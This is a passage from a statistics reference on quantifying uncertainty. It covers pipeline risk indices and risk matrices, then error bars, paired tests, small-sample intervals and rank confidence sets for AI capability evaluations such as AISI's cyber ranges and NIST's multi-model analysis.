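For the regression, PHMSA compared the threat weights from the 2017 to 2023 runs with significant incidents from 2018 to 2024. The agency says the results confirm the validity of the experts' weights for most factors. The results show that units with more points on those factors tend to have more incidents, but not that the weights are in the right proportion. A point for an incident and a point for the product add the same amount to a unit's score, but incident points had by far the strongest association with later incidents and product points the weakest. The odds ratios may not apply to the current index, because the agency raised the incident weights in 2024, after the runs in the regression. The same units appear in several years of data, and PHMSA's documentation includes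 no adjustment for this, so the intervals may be too narrow.

The sensitivity analysis has a similar limitation. The agency removes one factor at a time and records how much the average unit score falls. The product accounts for nearly two-thirds of the average score and incidents for less than 5%. However, a factor that adds the same amount to every unit's score could raise the average a lot without changing the ranking. An inspector would learn more from the number of systems that change tier when the agency removes each factor.

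To measure effectiveness, PHMSA looks at how long inspections took. Inspections that began in 2024 took an average of 57.44 days for 61 High systems, 30.93 days for 78 Medium systems and 30.86 days for 27 Low systems. PHMSA concludes that systems in higher tiers carry more risk and need more inspection effort, but it gives no standard deviations. The gap between High and Medium is probably real, because it would be significant unless the standard deviation exceeded about 79 days. The gap between Medium and Low is 0.07 days, which would be significant only if the standard deviation were below about 0.2 days. Longer pipelines also take longer to inspect and get more points for mileage, so inspection time could rise with the tier even if risk per mile did not.

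The other measure compares average threat weights between tiers. Averages that rise with the tier are weak evidence, since the agency uses the same weights to assign systems to tiers. Even so, the average weight for the product was slightly lower in the High tier (4.620) than in the Medium tier (4.710). The agency says it investigates such exceptions, but it doesn't discuss this one in the documentation.

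A more direct check would be to divide the number of later incidents in each tier by the number of systems or miles in that tier. In 2017, GAO suggested a similar check, which was to compare the pipelines involved in recent incidents with those in each tier. The regression relates incidents to individual factors, but the documentation gives no incident rate by tier.

Some risk factors are also missing from the index. After a 2023 audit by the transport department's inspector general, PHMSA said that it has no data on operating pressure for individual units and that it could not add the decade of installation before the 2029 run. Until then, two units can have the same score even if one is fifty years older than the other.

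### Why multiplied ratings resist significance tests

PHMSA describes its index as a combination of index scoring and failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product or process could fail. In the usual version, they rate each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number and address the failures with the highest numbers first.

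Suppose one failure has ratings of 9, 3 and 2 and another has 4, 4 and 4. Their risk priority numbers are 9 × 3 × 2 = 54 and 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the second ranks higher. If every rating could be one step too high or too low, the first failure could score anywhere from 16 to 120 and the second from 27 to 125. A one-step error is modest, since bridge inspectors' ratings of the same component often differed by two points or more.

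Engineers could reduce this error by asking more people to rate each failure, but the scale would still be a problem. The ratings are ordinal, which means they give an order without measuring how far apart the steps are. A severity of 8 is worse than a 4, but it may be ten times worse or only slightly worse. If the engineers doubled every severity rating above 5, the order of severities would stay the same, but the first failure would score 18 × 3 × 2 = 108 and overtake the second, even though nobody had learned anything new about either failure.

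An analyst could still collect ratings from twenty teams and test whether the average risk priority numbers of two failures differ. A small p-value would show that teams tend to give one failure a higher number on this scale, but not that the failure is riskier, because another equally valid numbering could give the opposite result.

Risk matrices have the same weakness. A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, and each cell has a colour or score. Suppose likelihood band 3 runs from 1% to 10% a year, likelihood band 4 runs from 10% to 100%, and severity band 3 covers losses of $1 million to $10 million. A hazard with a 9% chance of a $9 million loss scores 9 (3 × 3), and a hazard with an 11% chance of a $1.1 million loss scores 12 (4 × 3). The second hazard ranks higher, although the first has almost seven times the expected loss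 ($810,000 a year against $121,000).

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such reversals are a general problem. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. That pattern is common in engineering, where small leaks far outnumber explosions.

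The pipeline index has a firmer basis in some respects, because mileage and incident counts are real quantities. But the points assigned to them are chosen, and that choice can determine which unit ranks higher. For example, suppose a gas unit has the maximum incident weight, and a crude-oil unit has no incidents and a mileage weight of 2. If they have the same consequence factor and no other threat points, the gas unit leads 13 to 8 under the 2016 weights but trails 6 to 8 under the current ones.

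### Repairing an index

The simplest fix is to give each rating as a range and rank two items only if their score ranges don't overlap. The two failures above would then not be ranked against each other. A third failure with ratings of 9, 8 and 7 would score between 336 and 720, so it would rank above both. This comparison needs no assumption about how the errors are distributed, but it is cautious because it allows for every rating being wrong in the least favourable direction at once.

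The ranges still depend on the numbering of the scale. A stricter rule avoids this by comparing the ratings themselves. The third failure has ratings of 8, 7 and 6 at its lowest, and the failure with three 4s has at most 5, 5 and 5, so the third failure is worse under any numbering that keeps the order. The failure with ratings of 9, 3 and 2 could have a severity of 10, so its position relative to the third depends on the scale.

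A better repair, if there are enough data, is to estimate the weights from past failures. A logistic regression predicts the log of the odds of an incident by multiplying each factor by a coefficient and adding up the results. If two units differ by d₁, d₂ and so on in their factors, the difference in their log odds and its variance are

D = Σ βᵢdᵢ,

Var(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢdⱼ Cov(βᵢ, βⱼ),

where βᵢ is the estimated coefficient for factor i. Dividing D by its standard error gives an ordinary significance test.

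In the agency's regression, if two units differ only by one step in mileage, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of their odds of an incident is 4.1 to 5.2. If they differ only by one step in bare pipe, the interval is 1.2 to 35.3, so the direction of the difference is fairly clear but its size is almost unknown. Comparing units that differ in several factors also requires the covariances between the coefficients, which PHMSA doesn't publish. The fitted model should then be tested on incidents from a later year not used in the fitting, because weights can fit old data well and still predict badly. A regression on incidents estimates only how likely an incident is, so it doesn't assess the consequence factor.

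Simulation can show how errors in inputs and weights affect the tiers. The analyst gives each uncertain input and weight a distribution, draws one value from each distribution, recalculates every score and sorts the systems into tiers. After repeating this thousands of times, the analyst reports how often each system was in the top tier.

This invented example is small enough to calculate exactly. It has four systems, only one of which can be placed in the High tier. In each system, one unit with a consequence factor of 6 averages one incident every five years. That unit's record over the last three years adds 0, 1.5 or 4.5 points to the system score, and everything else is known.

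| System | Score before incident points | Chance of taking the High place |
|---|---|---|
| P | 30.0 | 68% |
| Q | 29.0 | 27% |
| R | 26.5 | 6% |
| S | 20.0 | 0% |

An ordinary ranking would show one High system and three others. The percentages show that Q could plausibly be the High system and S could not, so an agency with time for one extra inspection should inspect Q.

A simulation of the real index would have to treat errors in the records differently from errors in the weights. Record errors can be drawn separately for each unit, but each draw of the weights has to apply to all systems at once, because a mistaken weight for crude oil affects every crude-oil unit. Drawing separate weights for each system would exaggerate the uncertainty in comparisons between similar systems. It is also safer to simulate new incidents from a rate estimated from many similar units than from a unit's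 own three-year count, which already includes its good or bad luck.

The results depend on the distributions that the analyst chose. The simulation also can't account for a hazard that the index omits, so if P lands in the top tier in 68% of runs, that doesn't mean P has a 68% probability of being among the most dangerous systems. The percentage concerns only the boundary of the top tier, and describing the full range of ranks that P could hold requires a rank confidence set.

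### The dispute over probabilistic models

The agency has encouraged pipeline operators to move beyond index models in their own risk assessments. PHMSA's *Pipeline Risk Modeling* (2020) explains that an index score of 70 ranks a pipeline segment as riskier than one scoring 35, but does not mean it has twice the risk. The agency accepts index models for deciding which segments to assess first and for identifying possible safety measures. It says operators need further analysis to compare the benefits of those measures, weigh benefits against costs or decide how often to reassess a pipe. It calls probabilistic models the best practice for all of these decisions.

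A probabilistic model estimates risk in real units, such as failures per year, and uses distributions to represent uncertainty in its inputs. Suppose people dig near a pipeline twice a year. Each time, there is a 5% chance that nobody has marked the pipe, a 20% chance that the digger then hits it and a 10% chance that the hit causes a failure. Multiplying the four numbers gives 0.002 failures a year. If the 90% range for each of the three probabilities runs from half to double its estimate, the 90% range for the result is about 0.0006 to 0.0066.

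Suppose a second pipeline has an estimate of 0.004, with the same relative uncertainty. If the errors are independent, there is about a 75% chance that the second pipeline is really riskier. If both estimates use the same uncertain figure for how often a hit causes a failure, the error in that figure cancels and the comparison becomes more certain. Neither calculation is possible with index scores of 70 and 35.

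In a draft of the guide, PHMSA (2018) called index models "invalid" where the size of a difference matters, but in the final version it said only that using them this way is "more challenging".

In *American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers' Comments* (2018), the refiners' trade association had objected to the draft's wording. It argued that operators often lack the data for a probabilistic model, and that the generic averages they would use to fill the gaps are sometimes wrong. With an index, an operator can assume the worst about anything unknown, so missing data raises the score, which prompts someone to collect the data. The association also defended weights based on experience, and warned that it is easy to build a model that rates one risk as twice as large as another, but much harder to show that the rating is correct.

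Five other associations made a similar point in INGAA's *Joint-Industry Comments to PHMSA Concerning Gas & Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Risk Models*. They said that data quality and the availability of data on the operator's own system should be critical in choosing a model. The associations, which said that they and their representatives made up more than half of the agency's working group on risk models, also complained that the draft left out many of the group's discussions and recommendations.

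The PHMSA guide answers that a probabilistic model can use the same data as an index, and that poor data should appear as wide distributions. This is a good answer to the argument about missing data, because assuming the worst is a sensible way to prompt an inspection but confuses danger with ignorance. A coating that scores 10 because nobody has looked at it ranks above one that inspectors know to be an 8, and the score doesn't show that the two need different responses. A wide distribution for the uninspected coating would show that its condition is uncertain.

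Probabilistic models make predictions in real units, which are easier to check than index scores. If a model gives each of 1,000 segments a failure rate of 0.001 a year, it predicts about ten failures in ten years. Twenty failures would be strong evidence against the model, because if it were correct, the chance of twenty or more would be only about 0.3%. Index scores don't predict a number of failures, so the same record could show only whether the higher-scoring segments failed more often. The refiners are right, though, that probabilistic models also need validation, and a distribution that an expert has guessed can be as misleading as a guessed weight.

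PHMSA has not followed its own advice in ranking pipelines for inspection. It tells operators that the initial quality of their data should not be the main reason for choosing a model, yet it says that its own data on individual units are too limited to estimate absolute risk and that failures are too rare for a model to predict. Operators know far more about their own pipes, which partly reconciles the two positions. But most of PHMSA's threat factors were clearly associated with later incidents in its own regression. It could use that regression to publish an estimated incident probability for each unit, with an interval, beside the index score.

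## How to compute uncertainty for an AI capability score

An AI evaluator can repeat a test in hours, whereas a pipeline regulator may wait years for the next incident. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a model can solve a question on one run and fail it on the next. Repeating the test reduces the effect of this randomness, but it doesn't always make the score much more precise, because the score also depends on which questions are in the test. Some questions are harder than others, so a different set would give a different score. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of the subject, adds that hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure can also change the result.

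Much recent work on the statistics of AI tests starts from the formulas that Miller published in 2024, many of which come from the social sciences. For a test with n questions and K runs of each, the variance of the average score is

Var(score) = (B + W/K) / n,

where B is the variance of the model's true success rate from one question to the next, and W is the average variance of its results on the same question. The standard error is the square root of this. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra questions shrink both.

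In one of Miller's examples, the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes B = 1/12 and W = 1/6. The table applies these values to a test of 100 questions. The middle column is for generalized accuracy, and the last is for benchmark accuracy, where B drops out of the formula because the questions are fixed.

| Runs of each question | Standard error for generalized accuracy (points) | Standard error for benchmark accuracy (points) |
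|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 0 |

Four runs cut the error for generalized accuracy from 5.0 to 3.5 points, but no number of runs could get it below 2.9. If the evaluator instead collected the 400 answers from 400 different questions, the error would fall to 2.5. An evaluator who runs 100 questions four times and treats the results as 400 independent answers would also calculate 2.5 points, but the correct error is 3.5.

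If a model answers a multiple-choice question with a single word, the evaluator can also remove all the variation between runs (W) by using the probability that the model gave to the correct answer as the score. This doesn't work for tasks that require long reasoning or the use of tools, such as breaking into a network.

The other way, which Miller advises against, is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so on true-or-false questions a 60% success rate becomes 100% and a 40% success rate becomes 0%. In the example above, this triples B to 1/4. The standard error for a single run stays at 5 points, and extra runs can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also bias the score. If the success rates ranged from one third to 100%, the average would rise from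 67% to 75%.

### Groups of related questions

The formula above assumes that the questions are independent. In many tests they are not, because several questions are about the same passage or are translations of the same question. A model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several answers wrong, so each extra question about that passage adds less information than a question about a new one would.

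Miller's solution is the clustered standard error. For each pair of questions in the same group, the analyst multiplies the two scores' deviations from the average. If the questions in a group tend to succeed or fail together, these products are mostly positive and increase the variance:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the average score and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same group. If each group has m questions and any two scores in a group have a correlation of ρ, this multiplies the variance by

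1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which survey statisticians call the design effect. The standard error grows by its square root.

Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for real results from Anthropic's models. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500. Its standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, it rose by only 10%.

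The same correction can matter for dangerous-capability tests. Suppose the 100 tasks on which Model A scored 60% involve attacks on 20 software systems, with five tasks per system and a correlation of 0.5 between results on the same system. The design effect is 3, so the standard error rises from 4.9 to 8.5 points and the 95% interval widens from 50–70% to 43–77%.

Repeated runs of the same question also form a group. In the table's example, two runs of the same question have a correlation of B/(B + W), or one third. With four runs per question, the design effect is 2, so 400 answers give the same precision as 200 independent ones. The standard error is therefore 3.5 points, as in the table.

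### Two models on the same tasks

The comparison of Models A and B at the start of this reference assumed that each model was given its own random set of tasks. Evaluators usually give every model the same tasks, which allows a more precise comparison. Suppose A and B each attempt the same 200 tasks once. A solves 140 (70%) and B solves 128 (64%).

| | B solved | B failed |
|---|---|---|
| **A solved** | 110 | 30 |
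| **A failed** | 18 | 42 |

An unpaired test ignores the fact that the tasks were the same. It gives the six-point difference a standard error of

√(0.70 × 0.30/200 + 0.64 × 0.36/200) ≈ 4.7 points,

and a p-value of about 0.20. A paired test first calculates the difference on each task, which is 1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 if they had the same result. The variance of these differences is

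(30 + 18)/200 − 0.06² ≈ 0.236,

so the standard error is √(0.236/200), or 3.4 points. The p-value falls to about 0.08, and the 95% interval narrows from between −3 and +15 points to between −1 and +13. The result still isn't significant at the 5% level, but it is stronger evidence than the unpaired test suggested.

Pairing helps because the two models tend to fail the same tasks. Their results have a correlation of 0.46 here, and an unpaired test would need about 370 tasks per model to be as precise. If their results were uncorrelated, pairing wouldn't improve precision. Pairing also requires each model's result on every task, so an outsider who has only the two overall scores can't use it. It improves only the comparison between the models, so it doesn't help test whether one model is below a threshold.

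The variance of the paired differences also shows how many tasks a future test needs. For 80% power to detect a true difference d at the 5% level, the number of shared tasks is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / d².

With a variance of 0.236 and a difference of six points, this gives about 515 shared tasks, compared with about 960 per model for an unpaired test. Running each task more than once can partly make up for a shortage of tasks. In Miller's example with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited runs would reduce it only to 6.6 points.

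Some comparisons need corrections for both grouping and pairing. Miller's fictional model "Galleon" trails "Dreadnought" by 2.7 points on MGSM. An unpaired test with ordinary standard errors of 0.9 points for each model gives a p-value of about 0.03. When Miller groups the translations and pairs the answers, the standard error of the difference is 1.7 points and the p-value is about 0.11. Someone using the first test would therefore have claimed a significant difference that the data don't support.

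### Intervals for small tests

All of these calculations use the normal approximation. It relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results follows a roughly normal distribution. Evaluators often have too few results for the approximation to be accurate. Expert-written tasks are expensive, so tests can be small. *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites one with 15 competition problems and another with 75 machine-learning competitions. A larger test can have the same problem if the evaluator reports a separate score for each category.

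The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of the score is called the Wald interval. It fails on small tests because the standard error is calculated from the score. A perfect score gives an interval with no width, just as Model E's score of zero did. For a score of 9 out of 10, the interval extends to 109%. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults in real results from a tool-use test with 20 questions.

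Wilson's method calculates the standard error separately for each possible true rate. It keeps every rate that is within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed score. For an observed proportion p and z = 1.96, the limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a normal approximation. Its lower limit is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a score at least as high as the observed one, and its upper limit is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a score at least as low. This guarantees at least 95% coverage, but usually makes the interval wider than necessary.

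A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution for the true rate before the test. If all rates are equally likely beforehand and the model passes s of n tasks, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), and the interval is its middle 95%. Unlike a confidence interval, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate if the prior and the statistical model of the data are right.

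| Method | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Coverage with 20 tasks and a true rate of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 2–58% | 30–90% | 71–109% | 88% |
| Wilson | 11–60% | 31–83% | 60–98% | 96% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 7–65% | 26–88% | 55–100% | 99% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 11–61% | 31–83% | 59–98% | 96% |

In the last column, the Wald interval falls short mainly because a model with a true rate of 90% has a 12% chance of passing all 20 tasks. When that happens, the interval contains only 100% and excludes the true rate.

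Bowyer and colleagues checked the methods on 80,000 simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. On the small tests, the Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate much less often than they should have. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of them over Clopper–Pearson, which they consider too cautious. Clopper–Pearson is still a reasonable choice when understating a danger would be much worse than reporting a wide interval.

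In simulations of grouped questions, with five per group, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave intervals that were too narrow when there were few groups. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues had generated the data from that model's own assumptions, which gave it an advantage. When they repeated the simulations with data that didn't match its prior, its coverage was generally still at least as good as the normal approximation's.

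Bowyer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about paired comparisons, but they compared their Bayesian method only with normal approximations and the bootstrap. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more alternatives on simulated and real data with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo found that, for paired pass-or-fail results, an interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method and was much faster to compute. None of the bootstrap intervals reached its stated coverage for these results, even with 100 items.

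The Bonett–Price method adds one task to each of the two counts where the models disagree, then calculates the usual paired interval. This hardly changes the result for the 200 tasks above, but it can matter when there are few tasks. Suppose two models are tested on the same 15 tasks, and A solves four that B fails while B solves none that A fails. The usual paired interval for A's lead runs from about 4 to 49 points, which looks significant because it excludes zero, while the Bonett–Price interval runs from −2 to 49. Arawjo recommends calculating the p-value with a version of McNemar's test, which checks whether the tasks that only one model solved split more unevenly than coin tosses would. The p-value is about 0.06 for these 15 tasks and 0.09 for the 200.

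Arawjo, like Bowyer and colleagues, recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate. There is little reason to use the Wald interval instead on a small test, since both are computed from the same two numbers.

### Ten runs on one cyber range

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has published results that show how little a few runs can establish. It built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that a model attacks in 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates this would take a human 20 hours. In 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10.

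The exact (Clopper–Pearson) intervals are about 7–65% for GPT-5.5 and 26–88% for Mythos Preview. An analyst can compare the two models with Fisher's exact test. If they were equally capable, the nine successes would fall at random among the 20 attempts, and a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur about 37% of the time (p = 0.37). A common method of combining the two models' Wilson intervals gives a 95% interval of −12 to +60 points for the difference in success rates.

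Fisher's test is conservative with samples this small, as Bowyer and colleagues point out. A less strict version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split, gives a p-value of about 0.22. A Bayesian calculation with uniform priors gives about a 90% probability that Mythos Preview has the higher success rate on this range. The two results don't contradict each other because they measure different things, but the Bayesian probability depends on the prior. The results favour Mythos Preview but don't establish that its true success rate is higher.

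If the true rates were 30% and 60%, Fisher's test with ten attempts per model would give a significant result only about 12% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take about 40 attempts per model with an ordinary test of two proportions, and closer to 50 with Fisher's. That would be expensive, because AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (small units of text) per attempt.

An earlier version of Mythos Preview had also completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so the same calculation applies to the improvement between versions. AISI had further evidence that the newer version was stronger, because that version was the first model to complete the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

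The number of completed steps gives more information than a pass or fail. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the earlier version completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. However, ten attempts at 32 steps are not 320 independent trials, because a model that gets stuck early can't attempt the later steps, so an analyst needs the total for each attempt to calculate a standard error. The shaded bands in AISI's chart show the lowest and highest totals. They tend to widen as the number of attempts grows, whereas a confidence interval would narrow. Some models had ten attempts at the largest token budget and others only five, so the widths of their bands aren't directly comparable.

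All of these calculations concern success on one simulated network. In Miller's formula, more attempts reduce W/K, but n is still 1, so the uncertainty due to variation between networks doesn't shrink. A single network also can't be used to estimate how large that variation is. Adding a second network, Cooling Tower, raises n to 2. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded 60% of the time on one range and 30% on the other. A standard 95% interval for its average over all similar ranges, based on those two numbers, would be wider than the whole scale from 0 to 100%, and a hundred more attempts at each range would hardly change that. AISI does not use the two ranges for its estimates of time horizons, which are the lengths of task that models can complete at a given success rate.

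For those estimates, AISI uses a larger set of narrower cyber tasks and a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples both the tasks and the runs 1,000 times to account for variation in each. But only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the data put almost no upper limit on its time horizon. Resampling can't fix this because it only reuses observed results.

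### NIST's comparison of 22 models

Averages and standard errors treat each model separately. A generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, is a regression that can analyse several AI models together and estimate the difficulty of each question. NIST's analysts demonstrated the method in February 2026 in NIST AI 800-3, the publication that distinguishes benchmark from generalized accuracy. NIST calls it one promising approach and leaves the choice of method to the evaluator. In a simple version of a GLMM, the probability p that AI model j answers question i correctly satisfies

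ln(p / (1 − p)) = aⱼ + bᵢ,

where aⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is how easy the question is. The b values follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and the data determine its standard deviation. The analyst assumes that new questions would come from the same distribution.

To get generalized accuracy, the analyst averages the success probability over all values of b, which gives a different result from the success rate on an average question. A model with an ability of 1 answers an average question correctly 73% of the time. If b has a standard deviation of 2, the model's average over all questions is only about 66%, because it loses more on hard questions than it gains on easy ones. To get benchmark accuracy, the analyst averages over only the questions in the test.

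NIST applied these methods to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the common method of dividing the standard deviation of the results by √n gave intervals that were valid for generalized accuracy but far too wide for benchmark accuracy. Running each question several times narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy, and the GLMM narrowed them further while giving similar scores.

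The GLMM's extra precision depends on its assumptions. The simple version assumes that a question that is hard for one model is hard for all of them, apart from differences in overall ability. A model trained heavily on chemistry could violate this assumption. NIST says that its analysts found narrower intervals when the GLMM was well specified, and that the method offers some ways to check whether it is. An evaluator with thousands of questions and one model gains little from relying on these assumptions. The case for a GLMM is stronger when many models have answered the same small set of questions.

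Evaluators can also use the difficulty estimates to find problems with a test. The chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were especially hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. NIST suggests that people and AI models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. An evaluator who balanced a test by those labels could get a harder or easier set than intended.

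A GLMM can also separate the variation in a score between questions from the variation between runs on the same question. In BIG-Bench Hard, a group of models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models' results varied less between runs on the table task than on the logic task, but more between questions. By Miller's formula, repeated runs would improve precision more on the logic task, and new questions would improve it more on the table task.

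Some evaluators already use mixed models this way. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compares answers to the same prompts under several conditions, such as with and without web search. It gives each prompt its own random effect, so that repeated answers to one prompt don't count as independent evidence.

### HiBayES and tests with few data points

Evaluations of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, often have several layers. A test may have several categories, with a few tasks in each category and five runs of each task. Such tests are also often too expensive to run many times. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical framework for them, developed at AISI. The framework fits Bayesian versions of mixed models, with a separate term for each layer.

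A hierarchical model improves the estimate for one task by using results from similar tasks. Suppose previous tasks suggest that success rates in a category follow a Beta(2, 2) distribution, which is centred on 50%. If an AI model then passes a new task in 3 of 3 runs, the estimate for that task is (2 + 3)/(4 + 3), or 71%, instead of 100%. After 30 successes in 30 runs, it would be 94%, because the other tasks influence the estimate less as the number of runs grows. In a full hierarchical model, the analyst estimates the shape of this distribution from all the tasks at once and includes the uncertainty about that shape in the final interval.

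A hierarchical model can give misleading estimates if one task is really unlike the others. If an AI model is unusually good at one kind of attack, the estimate for that attack will be too low until there are enough runs to outweigh the data from the other tasks. An evaluator looking for a single dangerous skill should therefore report the raw counts beside the hierarchical model's estimates. The prior also matters more when a layer has few members. With only two cyber ranges, the data provide almost no information about how much success varies between ranges, so the width of the interval would depend mainly on the analyst's assumptions.

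*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares several methods on question-and-answer tests and an agent test. Methods that ignored the layers in the data gave biased estimates, which could make differences between models look significant when they weren't. Resampling whole groups accounted for the layers, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount and arrangement of the data. On the agent test, hierarchical Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to such changes. The Bayesian estimates were also less biased on the question-and-answer tests, which matters because a strong prior can make an estimate stable even when it is wrong.

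Bayesian methods can also help an evaluator decide when to stop. An evaluator who runs an ordinary significance test after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes adding runs until a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. It also recommends declaring a difference between two models only when their intervals don't overlap. That rule is too strict for the same reason as with confidence intervals, and it ignores pairing, so an interval for the difference would be better. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes another Bayesian stopping rule and a way to check it. The evaluator finishes all 2,000 trials, then uses HiBayES-style models to compare the full results with those up to the point where the rule would have stopped.

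The average success rate may also be the wrong quantity when someone can try an attack repeatedly. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a 30% chance of success on every task, its pass@10 is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If it has a 60% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest, its average is still 30%, but its pass@10 is only about 50%. An evaluator therefore has to estimate both the average success rate and how the rate varies between tasks. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) does this with a mixture of beta distributions, which can represent separate clusters of easy and hard tasks. With five trials per task, its estimates closely followed a reference based on 80 trials.

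## How uncertain scores become uncertain ranks

The error in a model's score usually depends only on that model's own results, but its rank also depends on the errors in every other model's score. Ranks also change in whole steps, so a difference of a single task can make two models swap places. If two models have true success rates of 62% and 56%, and each attempts a fresh sample of 50 tasks, the weaker model will score higher about a quarter of the time. If two models are equally good, testing them on more tasks will narrow the intervals around their scores but never settle which should rank higher.

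Statisticians studied this problem long before AI leaderboards existed, in league tables of schools, hospitals and surgeons. In *League Tables and Their Limitations*, Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) simulated plausible true scores for every institution, ranked the institutions in each simulation, and reported the range containing 95% of each institution's ranks. One example used New York State's published death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill each surgeon's patients were. The 17 surgeons' adjusted rates ranged from 1.0% to 5.5%, but Goldstein and Spiegelhalter could confidently place only five of them in the top or bottom half of the list.

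Critics of the New York programme had noted that 46% of surgeons moved from one half of the list to the other in a single year, and they blamed the adjustment. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter answered that such movement seems inevitable when people perform about equally well. They found the same problem in English exam results, estimating that about two thirds of all pairs of schools and colleges could not be separated after adjusting for pupils' earlier grades. They concluded that a ranking can be used to pick out a few extreme institutions for a closer look, but not to reach a verdict on any of them.

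More accurate scores do not always make ranks more certain. When Goldstein and Spiegelhalter applied a hierarchical model to teenage conception rates in Scottish health board areas, the estimate for each area became more accurate but the ranks became even more uncertain. The model pulls extreme estimates towards the average, which narrows the gaps between areas.

Small institutions are the hardest to rank. Marshall and Spiegelhalter warn in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* that comparisons may unjustifiably credit or penalise them, because a few lucky or unlucky cases can move them to either end of the table. A ranking of pipelines by incidents per mile would have the same weakness, since a single incident gives a short line a very high rate. Repeating the ranking each year doesn't help if the numbers stay small. In *Annual league tables of mortality in neonatal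 intensive care units*, the ranks of nine units fluctuated substantially over six years.

### How to calculate a rank confidence set

A rank confidence set gives the range of ranks that an item could truly hold. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, describe software that builds these sets from the differences between scores:

1. For every pair of items, calculate the difference between their scores and its standard error.
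2. Put an interval of ±c standard errors around each difference. Choose c so that, in 95% of repeated studies, all the intervals contain the true differences at the same time.
3. For each item, count the items that are significantly above it and those that are significantly below it. A difference is significant if its interval excludes zero.
4. The item's best possible rank is 1 plus the number of items significantly above it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of items minus the number significantly below it.

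Whenever all the intervals are right, all the rank sets are right too, so the rank sets have at least 95% coverage.

The usual value of c, 1.96, is too small because it allows a 5% chance of error for each pair. Five models make ten pairs. If all five were equally good, an analyst using 1.96 would find at least one false difference about 29% of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of pairs, so with ten pairs, each is allowed a 0.5% chance of error and c rises to about 2.81.

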